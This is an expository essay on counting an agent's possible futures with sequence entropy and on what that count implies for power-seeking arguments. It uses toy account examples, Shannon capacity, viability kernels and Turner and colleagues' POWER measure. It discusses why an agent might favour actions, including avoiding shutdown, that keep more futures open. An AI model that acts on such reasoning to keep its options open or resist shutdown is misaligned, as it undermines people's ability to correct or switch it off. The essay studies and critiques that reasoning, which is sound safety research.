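# Counting an agent's possible futures: sequence entropy and long-horizon power-seeking

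## What is being counted, and how fast does the count grow?

Sequence entropy measures how quickly an agent's possible futures multiply as one looks further ahead. An agent here is anything that chooses actions step by step, such as a robot or a language model working on a long software task. Its possible futures are the sequences of actions it could still carry out. With two options at every step, the number of sequences doubles with each additional step and exceeds a quadrillion after fifty. Numbers that large are awkward to compare directly, so mathematicians compare their growth rates instead. Entropy is that rate, usually expressed in bits per step.

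This matters for AI safety because an early action can determine which of these futures remain possible. If the number of futures grows at a faster exponential rate after one action than after another, the ratio between the two numbers also grows exponentially. Several authors have argued that, for many different goals, an agent will tend to take the action that leaves more futures open, and that this tendency could bring capable AI systems into conflict with people who want to limit them or switch them off. The argument draws on the mathematics of constrained sequences, theorems about power-seeking and, for real systems, measurements of trained agents. A literature search found no single work that combines all three.

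### Instrumental convergence and power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival or resources. In a leading statement of it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) said that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this into two claims. Goal Realization says that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The second claim needs its own argument because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, out of regard for other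 people's welfare, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A count of possible futures is relevant, at most, to Goal Realization.

Power-seeking means choosing actions that widen what the agent can later bring about. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In the paper, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Its measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a given state over many possible reward functions (rules that score the states), and its theorems about such goals rely on this measure. Counting action sequences is cruder, because an agent with two buttons wired to nothing can press them in a vast number of sequences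 but has no power. POWER, however, depends on which goals go into the average. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) generalises this worry, arguing that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. This may limit how much instrumental convergence predicts, though Tarsney expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

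### States, constraints and continuations

The count is based on a finite directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is a state, meaning everything about the agent's situation that affects what it can do next. Each arrow is an action that leads to exactly one next state. An action may lead back to the state it started from, and two different actions may lead to the same state. A trajectory is a path along the arrows, consisting of the sequence of actions and the states they lead to.

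Engineers who design codes for disk drives use the same diagrams. In *Finite-State Modulation Codes for Data Storage*, Marcus, Siegel and Wolf (1992) explain that if the arrows leaving any one state all have different labels, each path from that state produces a different sequence of labels, so counting the paths also counts the sequences. An agent's actions meet this condition automatically, because distinct actions have different labels even when they have the same result.

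Counting an agent's possible futures requires both a graph and a constraint, a rule that determines which sequences of actions qualify. The constraint might be physical possibility, the agent's permissions on a computer system, or a requirement that the agent stay in operation or finish some task. The horizon, n, is the number of further steps under consideration. A viable continuation is a sequence of further actions that meets the constraint throughout the horizon, and N_n(v) is the number of viable n-step continuations from state v. This number depends on the constraint, so two people who disagree about how many futures an agent has may have different constraints in mind.

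### Three accounts

Suppose an agent is about to start work on a computer system, and its first action permanently places it in one of three situations. It can open a full account, which offers two options, 0 and 1, at every step. It can open a restricted account, which offers the same options but never allows 1 twice in a row. Or it can stop, after which it can only stay stopped. Option 1 could be writing to a shared disk and option 0 reading from it, but the count is the same whatever the options represent. The permanence matters because if the agent could move freely among the three situations, they would all have the same long-run growth rate.

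The full account has 2ⁿ sequences of n steps. In the restricted account, a sequence that begins with 0 can continue with any viable sequence of n − 1 steps. A sequence that begins with 1 must take 0 next, and can then continue with any viable sequence of n − 2 steps. The count for n steps is therefore the sum of the counts for n − 1 and n − 2 steps. *A Constrained Coding Approach to Error-Free Half-Duplex Relay Networks* (2011) gives the same recurrence for this rule. There are 2 viable sequences of one step and 3 of two steps, so the counts are Fibonacci numbers.

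| Further steps | Full account | Restricted account | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 144 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17,711 | 1 |
| 50 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 | 32,951,280,099 | 1 |

These figures, like the other numbers given here for the three accounts, are original calculations by a standard method and not published results.

Both accounts offer two options on the first step, but by the fiftieth step the full account has about 34,000 times as many continuations as the restricted one (1.13 × 10¹⁵ against 3.3 × 10¹⁰), and this ratio doubles about every 3.3 steps. Of all the sequences open to the agent at the outset, including its first action, 99.997% begin with the full account. We can use this percentage to forecast the agent's behavior only with a further premise about how the agent picks among the sequences, and most of the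 dispute is about such premises.

The graph in this example has nearly the same shape as one that Turner and colleagues use to illustrate their theory. In their graph, one branch ends in a terminal state, another leads to two states but lets the agent stay in only one of them, and a third leads to two states and lets it stay in either.

### From a count to a rate

The entropy rate from state v is the limit of (1/n) log₂ N_n(v) as n grows, where N_n(v) is the number of viable continuations of n steps from v. It is exactly 1 bit per step for the full account, 0.694 for the restricted account, and 0 for the stop.

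The definition goes back to 1948, when Shannon studied how much a telegraph line could carry in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon wrote N(T) for the number of different signals that a noiseless channel permits in time T, and defined the channel's capacity as the limit of log N(T)/T as T grows. The logarithm is used partly for convenience. Doubling the time roughly squares the number of possible messages, which doubles its logarithm, so the logarithm grows linearly while the count grows exponentially. A teletype machine that can send any of 32 symbols in any order has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol, because 32 = 2⁵.

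Shannon's harder case was telegraphy, where a dot takes two units of time, a dash four, a space between letters three and a space between words six, and no space may follow another. He drew this rule as a graph with two states, one for when the last symbol was a space and one for when it wasn't. Apart from the timing, this is the same as the restricted account, with spaces in place of option 1. Shannon calculated the telegraph's capacity as 0.539 bits per unit of time.

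The growth rate is a long-run limit, so the rate over a finite number of steps can differ slightly from it. The restricted account's 32,951,280,099 continuations over 50 steps amount to 34.9 bits, or 0.699 per step, slightly above the limit of 0.694. At ten steps the figure is 0.717. The limit always exists for a rule of this kind. Any permitted sequence of m + n steps consists of a permitted sequence of m steps followed by a permitted sequence of n steps, so the logarithm of the combined count is at most the sum of the two separate logarithms. Any quantity with that property converges when divided by the number of steps. *Entropy of subordinate shift spaces* (2014) uses this inequality and concludes that a system with entropy h has roughly 2^(nh) sequences of length n. It also notes that any system with only finitely many infinite sequences has entropy zero. The stopped agent is the simplest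 such system. An agent with a rate of zero may still have several possible futures, but their number does not grow exponentially.

### How to compute the rate

The first step is to exclude dead ends, which are states that may satisfy the constraint now but from which every path eventually breaks it. In viability theory, which Aubin set out in 1991, the remaining states form the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the kernel, for an agent with finitely many states and predictable moves, as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure at all later times. From any state outside the kernel, the agent fails in a finite number of steps whatever it does. An action is viable if it starts and ends in the kernel.

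*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a procedure for finding the kernel. It starts with every action that does not fail immediately. Each pass removes every action that leads to a removed state, then every state with no actions left. The procedure stops when a pass removes nothing, which must happen eventually if the graph is finite. If a chain of states leads only to failure, each pass removes the last state remaining in the chain.

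The three accounts have no dead ends, so suppose we add one by giving the full account a third option, which lets the agent's licence lapse. The lapsed state is allowed, but every action from it breaks the rules. Trimming removes the lapsed state, then the option that leads to it, and leaves the original two options. Counting all the options on offer would give three per step and an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, but the true rate is still 1 bit per step.

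By definition, a sequence that lapses on the last step still counts as a viable continuation, since it has met the constraint for all n steps. Including these sequences raises the 50-step total by half, from 1.13 × 10¹⁵ to 1.69 × 10¹⁵. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) handles the distinction with a "viability kernel until time k", the set of states from which one can keep to the rules for k steps. This set shrinks or stays the same as k increases, and if it eventually stops changing, it is the full kernel. Trimming does not change the growth rate as long as it does not remove the starting state. An agent that enters a doomed state can never get back to a safe one and can last only a bounded number of steps, so the extra sequences multiply the total by a bounded factor. The logarithm of that factor, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows.

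An adjacency matrix represents the surviving graph as a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the number of actions leading from state i to state j. The restricted account needs two states, because the agent only has to remember whether it has just used option 1.

| From / to | Option 1 available | Option 1 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 available | 1 | 1 |
| Option 1 blocked | 1 | 0 |

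From the upper state, option 0 leads back to the same state and option 1 leads to the lower one. From the lower state, the only move is option 0, which makes option 1 available again.

Multiplying the matrix by itself counts longer paths. Any two-step path from i to j passes through some middle state k, so the number of such paths is the number of actions from i to k times the number from k to j, summed over all k. That sum is the rule for multiplying matrices. Similarly, the nth power of the matrix, Aⁿ, gives the number of n-step paths between every pair of states, and N_n(v) is the sum of row v. For the restricted account, the third power has rows (3, 2) and (2, 1), so there are 5 three-step continuations when option 1 is available at the start and 3 when it is not, which agrees with the Fibonacci recurrence. Marcus and colleagues swap the 0s and 1s, forbidding two 0s in a row, and get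 the same totals.

The last step gets the growth rate from the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. A number λ is an eigenvalue if there is a column of weights, one per state and not all zero, for which applying the matrix multiplies every weight by λ. For the restricted account, this condition reduces to λ² = λ + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The matching weights are λ for the state where option 1 is available and 1 for the state where it is blocked. The matrix turns these into λ + 1 and λ, which are λ times the old weights because λ + 1 = λ².

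This explains why the eigenvalue controls the count. With no steps to go, each state has exactly one continuation, the empty one, so the column of counts starts as (1, 1). Entry by entry, that column is at most the weights (λ, 1) and at least the same weights divided by λ. Applying the matrix n times preserves both inequalities, because the matrix has no negative entries, and multiplies the weights by λⁿ. The number of n-step continuations from the upper state is therefore between λⁿ and λⁿ⁺¹. If we take base-2 logarithms and divide by n, both bounds approach log₂ λ, about 0.6942, as n grows.

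The general theorem is that the capacity equals the base-2 logarithm of the largest real eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. Shannon proved a version that allows symbols of different durations, and the Perron–Frobenius theory of matrices without negative entries guarantees that the eigenvalue exists. The full account is a single state with two loops, so its matrix is (2) and its rate is 1. The stop has the matrix (1) and a rate of 0. When a graph has separate parts, the matrix should include only the states that the agent can reach from its current state. The example's whole five-state graph, with the starting state and all three situations, has a largest eigenvalue of 2, which is correct for an agent that has yet to choose but not for one already confined to the restricted account.

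The count so far doesn't involve probabilities. An agent with the full account that picks option 0 every time is perfectly predictable, yet it still has 2⁵⁰ continuations open. The entropy rate is also the most randomness per step that any way of behaving can produce under the constraint. *On normality in shifts of finite type* (2018) gives the golden-ratio value for the rule against two 1s in a row and cites a theorem that exactly one probability distribution attains the maximum. With the restricted account, an agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it has a choice generates only 0.667 bits per step. To reach the maximum of 0.694, it must instead take option 0 with probability 0.618, because a move to option 0 leaves about 1.6 times as many continuations as a move to option 1. Over a long run, it then uses option 1 on about 28% of steps. *Letter frequency in shifts of finite type with one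 forbidden word* (2026) derives frequencies of this kind from the same eigenvalue and weights.

### Other constraints, other rates

After Shannon, both pure mathematicians and engineers developed the theory. The mathematicians studied shifts of finite type, the sets of infinite sequences defined by forbidding a finite list of short blocks. The standard first example is the golden mean shift, the set of sequences of 0s and 1s that avoid 11. Douglas Lind and Brian Marcus's textbook, *An Introduction to Symbolic Dynamics and Coding*, devotes one chapter to such systems and another to their entropy. The engineers needed constrained sequences for magnetic disks, where certain patterns of 0s and 1s are hard to read back reliably. *Codes for Digital Recorders* (Immink, Siegel and Wolf, 1998) traces that work to Shannon's paper. A rule common in commercial drives around 1990 required two to seven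 0s between consecutive 1s.

For the engineer, capacity is the upper limit on how many bits of data a code can store per recorded bit. If the capacity is 0.694, a code can store two bits of data in every three recorded bits, since two thirds is below the limit, but no code can store three in every four. In the 1980s, Adler, Coppersmith and Hassner brought the mathematicians' methods into code design.

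The engineering cases show how sensitive the growth rate is to the exact rule. Suppose the restricted account forbade the pattern 1, 0, 1 instead of 1, 1. The agent could then use option 1 any number of times in a row, but once it stopped, it would have to go at least two steps without it before using it again. *Inverse Design of Finite-State Channels by Dynamic Measure Matching* (2026) models this rule with three states, which record how much of the forbidden pattern has just occurred: none, a 1, or a 1 followed by a 0. The largest eigenvalue is 1.7549, so the rate is 0.811 bits per step. Although both rules forbid a single short pattern and would casually be called minor restrictions on option 1, this one allows about 2.07 × 10¹² continuations over 50 steps, some sixty times as many as the rule against 1, 1.

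The rule for which futures count can change how an agent's first actions compare, as well as the totals. If every physically possible future counts, shutting down has one continuation. If only futures in which the agent keeps operating count, shutting down has none, and the logarithm of that count is undefined. Adopting the second rule therefore builds the assumption that shutdown is bad into the count, before any argument about the agent's goals.

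A task requirement can matter even more. Suppose the agent must use option 1 exactly once in 50 steps, for example to send a single message, and otherwise only read. The full account then has 50 viable continuations, one for each step at which the agent could send the message. The restricted account also has 50, because the rule against using option 1 twice in a row never applies. Both counts grow in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially, so both rates are zero and the full account's 34,000-fold advantage disappears. If the agent must instead use option 1 at least once, each account loses only the all-0s sequence, and the rates stay at 1 and 0.694.

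## When can one early action make the set exponentially larger?

One action can change the growth rate of the set only if it leaves the agent unable to get back to the fastest-growing part of the graph. If the agent can get back, the action changes the count by no more than a fixed factor, however long the horizon. In the three-account example, the first choice was permanent by stipulation, which is why the full account's advantage over the restricted one kept doubling. (As before, numbers without a named source are original calculations.)

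### When the agent can always go back

A graph is strongly connected if the agent can get from every state to every other. Mathematicians also call such a graph irreducible (the term used in *Shifts of Finite Type Obtained by Forbidding a Single Pattern*, 2024) and any other graph reducible. The restricted account is strongly connected on its own, because using option 1 blocks that option for one step and using option 0 unblocks it.

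All states in a strongly connected graph have the same entropy rate. If the agent can get from state u to state v in d steps, it can then follow any continuation from v, so u has at least as many continuations of n + d steps as v has of n steps. The same is true in the other direction, perhaps with a different delay. A fixed delay doesn't change a long-run rate, so the two states' rates are equal. *Maximal Entropy Random Walks in Z* (Duboux, Gerin and Offret, 2025) gives a more detailed version, in which the number of n-step paths from one state to another grows roughly as λⁿ, with the same λ for every pair of states.

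The counts can still differ. In the restricted account, the number of continuations is a Fibonacci number when option 1 is available and the preceding Fibonacci number when it is blocked. The ratio is 2 with one step to go, 1.5 with two and 1.667 with three, and by ten steps it settles at about 1.618. An agent that uses option 1 now has about 38% fewer continuations than one that uses option 0, whether the horizon is 20 steps or 20,000.

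The figure of 1.618 is also the ratio between the two weights in the leading eigenvector, the column of weights that the adjacency matrix multiplies by λ. The lecture notes *Symbolic Dynamics and Subshifts of Finite Type* (2018) prove that the nth power of the matrix, divided by λⁿ, approaches a fixed table whose rows all have the same proportions, each scaled by its state's weight. A state's count is the sum of its row in the nth power, so the ratio between two states' counts approaches the ratio between their weights.

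The proof requires the graph to be aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its loops have no common factor greater than 1. Consider an agent that alternates between sending one of two requests and waiting a step for the reply. Every loop in its graph has an even length. Starting with a request, the agent has 2, 2, 4 and 4 continuations for horizons of one to four steps. Starting with a wait, it has 1, 2, 2 and 4. The ratio of the two counts alternates between 2 and 1, so it stays bounded but never converges to the eigenvector's value, √2.

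### The delay bound

A simple argument limits the advantage without using eigenvectors. Suppose the agent must choose between a better position v and a worse position u, and from u it could still reach v in d steps. Let b be the largest number of options it could have at any step after v.

From u, the agent can spend d steps getting to v and then follow any continuation of the remaining n − d steps, so N_n(u) ≥ N_{n−d}(v). Every n-step continuation from v consists of n − d steps followed by d more, each with at most b options, so N_n(v) ≤ b^d × N_{n−d}(v). Dividing the second inequality by the first gives

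N_n(v) / N_n(u) ≤ b^d.

This bound does not depend on the horizon n. If the agent never has more than two options and could reach the better position in three steps, taking that position now multiplies the count by at most 2³ = 8. The full account's 34,000-fold advantage at 50 steps would shrink to at most 8-fold if the holder of a restricted account could upgrade within three steps. The argument requires only a route from the worse position to the better one, not that the whole graph be strongly connected.

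If the graph is strongly connected and aperiodic, the ratio of the counts approaches the ratio of the weights as the horizon grows. In that limit λ can replace b, which usually makes the bound tighter. By the definition of an eigenvector, λ times a state's weight equals the total weight of the states that its actions lead to. One step can therefore multiply the weight by at most λ, and d steps by at most λ^d. In the restricted account, the agent is one step from unblocking option 1, so the bound is 1.618, which equals the actual ratio. Liu and He (2021), in *Revisiting the Maximum Principal Ratio of Graphs*, trace a bound of this type to work by Schneider in 1958. In *Characterizing graphs of maximum principal ratio*, Tait and Tobin (2015) derive a slightly tighter one for graphs in which every link works in both directions. There, λ times a state's weight is at least the combined weight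 of the previous and next states on the path, so the weights rise more slowly.

### One-way choices

Any finite graph divides into strongly connected parts joined by one-way links. An agent that leaves a part can never return to it, because two parts that could reach each other would be a single part. Bondarenko (2018), in *Dynamics of piecewise linear maps and sets of nonnegative matrices*, gives the rule that the growth rate from a state is the largest rate among the parts the agent can still reach. *Flow Equivalence of Shift Spaces* (2015) quotes the corresponding theorem for a whole graph from a standard textbook.

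The growth rate is at least that of the fastest part, because the agent can get there in a fixed number of steps and stay. It is also no higher, because a path can cross between parts only a limited number of times. Within each part, the number of possible stretches of path grows no faster than in the fastest part, and the number of ways to time the crossings grows only as a power of n.

Before choosing an account, the agent has a rate of 1 bit per step, because it can still reach the full account. Choosing the full account keeps the rate at 1, choosing the restricted account lowers it to 0.694, and stopping lowers it to 0. No action can raise the rate, because the rate before a choice equals the highest rate available after it. So an action can make the set exponentially larger only compared with alternatives that lower the rate. Each step multiplies the ratio of full to restricted continuations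 by about 2/1.618, or 1.236. The ratio is about 7 at 10 steps, 34,000 at 50 and 1.4 billion at 100.

Thorstad presents a similar example from Turner and colleagues as a choice between shutting down and entering one of two rooms that the agent can never leave. The right-hand room corresponds to the full account. Turner and colleagues' theorems rank it above the left-hand room, and both rooms above shutdown. The entropy rates give the same order. If a corridor of d steps led from the left-hand room to the right-hand one, the two rooms would have equal entropy rates, and going right at the start would multiply the number of possible futures by at most 2^d.

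Irreversibility is necessary for a change of rate but not sufficient. An agent that must choose permanently between two identical accounts loses nothing by either choice. When parts with equal rates form a chain, an irreversible move reduces the number of available sequences but leaves the rate unchanged. Suppose the holder of a full account can move once, permanently, to a second server with the same two options. There are 2ⁿ sequences in which it never moves and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in which it does, because the move takes up one of the n steps. The total is 1 + n/2 times the number available to an agent that starts on the second server, which is 26 times at 50 steps and 51 times at 100. This ratio grows only linearly with the horizon, so both positions have a rate of 1.

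Bondarenko's general formula, which builds on earlier work by Rothblum, covers this case. The count grows as n^(k−1) × βⁿ, where β is the largest eigenvalue of any part the agent can reach and k is the most parts with that eigenvalue the agent can visit on a single route. Here k is 2. With three servers in a row, the advantage over the last server alone would grow as n².

A change of rate can also be too small to matter. Bondarenko lists the standard fact that permanently deleting any state from a strongly connected graph lowers the rate. Deleting a single action also lowers it. *On structure of topological entropy for tree-shift of finite type* (2021) points out that a deletion from a one-way graph may not change the rate. For example, if the restricted account were abolished, an agent that has yet to choose would still have a rate of 1.

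Suppose the agent has the full account but permanently loses the ability to use option 1 ten times in a row. Its rate falls from 1 to 0.9993. The unrestricted agent has 5% more continuations at 100 steps, 63% more at 1,000 steps, and about 135 times as many at 10,000 steps. The ratio grows exponentially, but it takes about 1,400 steps to double, so the loss makes little difference to an agent with a 100-step task.

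### Long detours

In the opposite case, the advantage is enormous but has a limit. Suppose the agent can have the full account now or join a waiting list for 20 steps, during which it can only wait. Immediate access gives it 2 times as many possible futures at one step, 4 times as many at two steps and 1,048,576 times as many at 20 steps. The ratio then stays at that value, which is exactly the delay bound, 2²⁰. Over the first 20 steps, the waiting list and a permanent stop give the same counts.

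The apparent exponential growth can last much longer than the detour if the agent has something else to do in the meantime. Suppose an agent with a restricted account can apply for the full account whenever option 1 is available. The application takes 20 steps, during which the agent can do nothing else.

| Further steps | Full ÷ restricted, no upgrade possible | Full ÷ restricted, 20-step upgrade possible |
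|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 493 | 246 |
| 50 | 34,000 | 16,000 |
| 70 | 2.4 million | 215,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 billion | 262,000 |
| 200 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 262,000 |

The right-hand column starts at about half the left-hand one because the option to begin an application roughly doubles the restricted account's count. The two columns then grow at nearly the same pace up to 50 steps, so someone who saw only those rows might conclude that both choices were permanent. After that, the right-hand column levels off at 2¹⁸, or 262,144.

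It levels off so late because the agent needs many later steps to make up for the choice it loses during the detour. An agent that applies gives up twenty steps in the restricted account, worth about 14 bits of choice (20 × 0.694). It then gains 0.306 bits on every step after the upgrade, so it needs about 45 of those steps to recover the loss, or 65 steps in total. In the exact count, sequences that complete the upgrade begin to outnumber the others at a horizon of 63 steps, close to this estimate. At much shorter horizons, very few of the restricted account's continuations complete the upgrade, so its count grows at almost the same rate as it would without them. A smaller gain per step would delay the turning point further.

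Physicists have studied similar bottlenecks with the maximal entropy random walk, a process that makes all paths of a given length between two given points equally likely. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) examines this walk on a square grid with a small fraction of the links removed at random. In the long run, the walker concentrates in the largest roughly circular region with no missing links. Before that, it spends long periods in smaller intact regions, which are hard to leave because of "entropy barriers". To reach a larger intact region, the walker must first cross areas with missing links, where the number of paths grows more slowly.

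Ochab (2012), in *Maximal Entropy Random Walk*, measured how long such crossings take. The graphs were ring-shaped ladders with two equal intact regions, separated by gaps where one to ten rungs were missing. The time for the walker to become equally likely to be in either region grew exponentially with the length of the gap, by a factor of about 2.6 per missing rung on very large ladders, according to the fitted formula. For an ordinary random walker, which picks among neighbouring points with equal probability, the time depended on the size of the ladder and not on the gap. These results are about a walker that samples paths evenly, and an agent with a goal might cross a gap at once. Still, they show that the region where an agent starts can dominate a count of its paths for a long time, even when every step is reversible.

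For graphs with two-way links, the most extreme case is known exactly. Tait and Tobin proved that, among sufficiently large connected graphs with a given number of points, a kite has the greatest ratio between its largest and smallest weights. A kite is a cluster in which every point links to every other, with a single long path attached. Liu and He showed that this result holds for all sizes from 5,000 points upward. In the 5,000-point kite, more than 4,000 of the points lie on the path, and Liu and He's bounds imply that the ratio has over 12,000 digits. An agent at the far end of the path can always walk to the cluster, so it has the same entropy rate as an agent starting anywhere else, but it can't get there within a horizon of less than about 4,000 steps.

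### Chance events

So far each action has led to exactly one next state. When chance also plays a part, the count depends on whether it includes events that the agent doesn't choose. A stopped agent next to a machine that tosses a coin at every step has 2ⁿ possible histories after n steps, but only one sequence of actions. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, study the unpredictability of an agent's whole path, which comes from both its own choices and random events. This measure suits a patrol robot that should be hard to follow, which is one of their applications. It would overstate the stopped agent's options, because it would include the coin tosses.

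Savas and colleagues also distinguish the total entropy of a path from its rate per step. Consider an agent that can only wait or stop for good. It has n + 1 possible sequences of n steps, so its entropy rate is zero. If it waits with probability 99% at each step, its total entropy is about 8 bits, and with 99.9% it is about 11 bits. Every such policy gives a finite total, but there is no upper limit across policies, so Savas and colleagues call the maximum entropy "unbounded".

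Another way to include chance is to count plans. A plan specifies an action for every contingency, so it has the shape of a tree that branches at each chance event. With a coin toss after every step, a ten-step plan contains 1,023 decisions (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), and the full account has 2¹⁰²³ plans. These counts grow so fast that one has to divide their logarithm by the number of decisions instead of the number of steps. Petersen and Salama (2017), in *Tree shift topological entropy*, define entropy for labelled trees this way and prove that it is at least as large as the entropy of ordinary sequences under the same restrictions. For the restricted account, the tree entropy is 0.734 bits per decision, compared with 0.694 for sequences.

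Positions differ much more when we count plans instead of sequences. At ten steps, the full account has only 7 times as many sequences as the restricted one but about 2²⁷² times as many plans. Getting the full account three steps late still reduces the count by at most a fixed factor, but that factor is 128 for plans, compared with 8 for sequences, because the agent loses seven contingent decisions instead of three.

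The rule for one-way graphs also fails for plans. *Topological Entropy for Shifts of Finite Type Over Z and Trees* (2020) shows that a one-way system can have more entropy than any of its parts, and *On structure of topological entropy for tree-shift of finite type* finds that whether this happens depends on how the parts connect. For example, the agent that can only wait or stop has no choice to make while waiting forever or staying stopped, so each part has zero entropy. But the agent can make the moment of stopping depend on the coin tosses. Over five steps it has 6 sequences and 458,330 plans, and in the long run its plans amount to 0.588 bits per decision. Most of those decisions are about situations that will never arise, which is a reason to prefer sequences when asking what the agent could actually go through.

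Whether the agent gets back to the better position can also depend on chance. If an attempt takes d steps and succeeds with probability p, the delay bound for the average number of continuations becomes b^d/p. With two options, three steps and a 10% chance of success, the bound is 80. The average can mislead if the agent has only one attempt and failure leaves it in the restricted account for good. Nine agents in ten then end up with the lower growth rate, but the average count keeps growing at the higher rate because of the one in ten that succeeds.

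By contrast, a constant risk of losing everything lowers the growth rate itself. If the full account had a 19% chance of closing permanently at each step, the average number of sequences an agent could complete would grow no faster than in a restricted account that never closes.

### What to look for

A good test of an early action is whether the agent could still reach the alternative it turned down. This is more informative than counting the options at the moment of choice, since the full and restricted accounts both offer two on the first step. If the agent could never reach the alternative, the action is irreversible, and the next step is to compare how fast the number of remaining futures grows on each side. If the agent could reach it only by a long detour, the effect depends on whether the horizon is long enough to make the detour worthwhile.

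The answer may also change with time, because opportunities close. A deadline makes a graph one-way even if every ordinary action in it is reversible, because the state must then include the time left, which only decreases. Suppose an agent with a restricted account can upgrade it in a single step, but only during the next five steps. Declining any one of the first four offers shrinks the set of possible futures by at most a factor of 2, because the agent can accept the next offer. Declining the fifth shrinks the set by a factor that passes 34,000 within about 50 steps and never stops growing.

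When a detour and a deadline occur together, the agent's last chance to start comes before the stated deadline. If the agent must complete a 20-step application by step 30, it has to begin by step 11. If it carries on with its ordinary work at step 11, the growth rate of its set of possible futures falls from 1 to 0.694, even though it has done nothing unusual and the offer formally stays open for another 19 steps.

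## Why would agents with unknown goals choose the larger set?

Losing a large set of futures matters to an agent only if its goals would have led it to one of them. Counting arguments aim to predict the agent's first action without knowing its goals. One takes a wide range of possible goals, works out the share for which each action is best, and treats a large share as evidence that the agent will take that action. How closely this share follows the number of futures depends on which goals are in the range and on how well the agent controls the results of its actions. (Numbers without a named source are again original calculations.)

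### When every trajectory has its own utility

Suppose an agent assigns each trajectory a utility, which measures how well that trajectory serves the agent's goals, and follows the one with the highest utility. We don't know the utilities, so we treat them as independent draws from a single continuous distribution, which means ties have probability zero. Each of the M trajectories then has a 1/M chance of having the highest utility, so a set of K trajectories contains the best one with probability K/M.

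For the three accounts, this premise turns a share of sequences into a forecast. Full-account sequences make up 99.997% of those open to the agent over 50 further steps, so the best sequence begins with the full account with that probability. The odds of the full account against the restricted one are the ratio of their counts, about 34,000 to 1. In logarithms,

log₂(odds) = log₂ N_n(full) − log₂ N_n(restricted) ≈ n × (1 − 0.694).

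The log-odds therefore grow in proportion to the horizon, and the rate is the difference between the entropy rates. At 50 steps, the approximation gives 15.3 bits and the exact count gives 15.1. If the agent could still reach the larger set later, the delay bound limits these odds as it limits the ratio of the counts.

The result holds whenever the distribution over goals is symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two trajectories gives an equally likely goal. The utilities don't have to be independent, and their distribution can be flat, bell-shaped or long-tailed. Distributions over ordinary goals often lack this symmetry. For example, a goal might depend only on how often the agent uses option 1. An agent that wants to use it as often as possible needs the full account, while one that wants to use it as little as possible can choose 0 every time in either account. If these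 two goals are equally likely, half of such agents prefer the full account and half are indifferent, at any horizon.

If an agent cares only whether it succeeds, the larger set is an advantage only when success is so rare that the smaller set might contain no successful sequence. Suppose one sequence in a million succeeds. Over 50 steps, the restricted account then offers about 33,000 successful sequences and the full account more than a billion, but the agent needs only one, so it has no reason to prefer either account. If only one sequence in a trillion succeeds, the restricted account has about a 3% chance of containing any successful sequence, while the full account should contain about 1,100.

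### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from rewards for individual states instead of utilities for whole trajectories. Their measure of power at a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, and the average is over the chosen distribution of reward functions. V\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, if each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The weights on all later rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

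Applying this to the three accounts requires each state to record which option the agent last used. Otherwise both options in the full account lead to the same state, and the account has no more POWER than the stop. With that change, the holder of a full account can remain in the state for 0 or the state for 1. The holder of a restricted account can remain in the state for 0 but can visit the state for 1 at most every other step. The rooms in Turner and colleagues' example have the same patterns. For rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a POWER of 1/2 for the stop, the average of one draw, and 2/3 for the full account, the average of the larger of two draws. For the restricted account the formula is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.583 as the agent becomes more patient.

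The gaps between these values are small and don't grow with the horizon. POWER cannot exceed the average value of the highest reward in the environment, so an exponentially larger set of futures never has exponentially more POWER. As a counterpart to the delay bound, Turner and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

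POWER assumes that the agent knows how to make the best use of its position. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine a state with an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to one outcome, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent can choose any of the three, but an agent that has to learn by trial and error will in practice find only the third. It would have more real choice in a state with two outcomes that are easy to find. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such agents that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows.

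### What "most goals" means

If the only reward function in the POWER average is one that rewards being stopped, the stop has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold across rearrangements of the rewards. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but changes which states get them. A reward function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. They call an action better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. The same definition works for orbits of distributions over reward functions.

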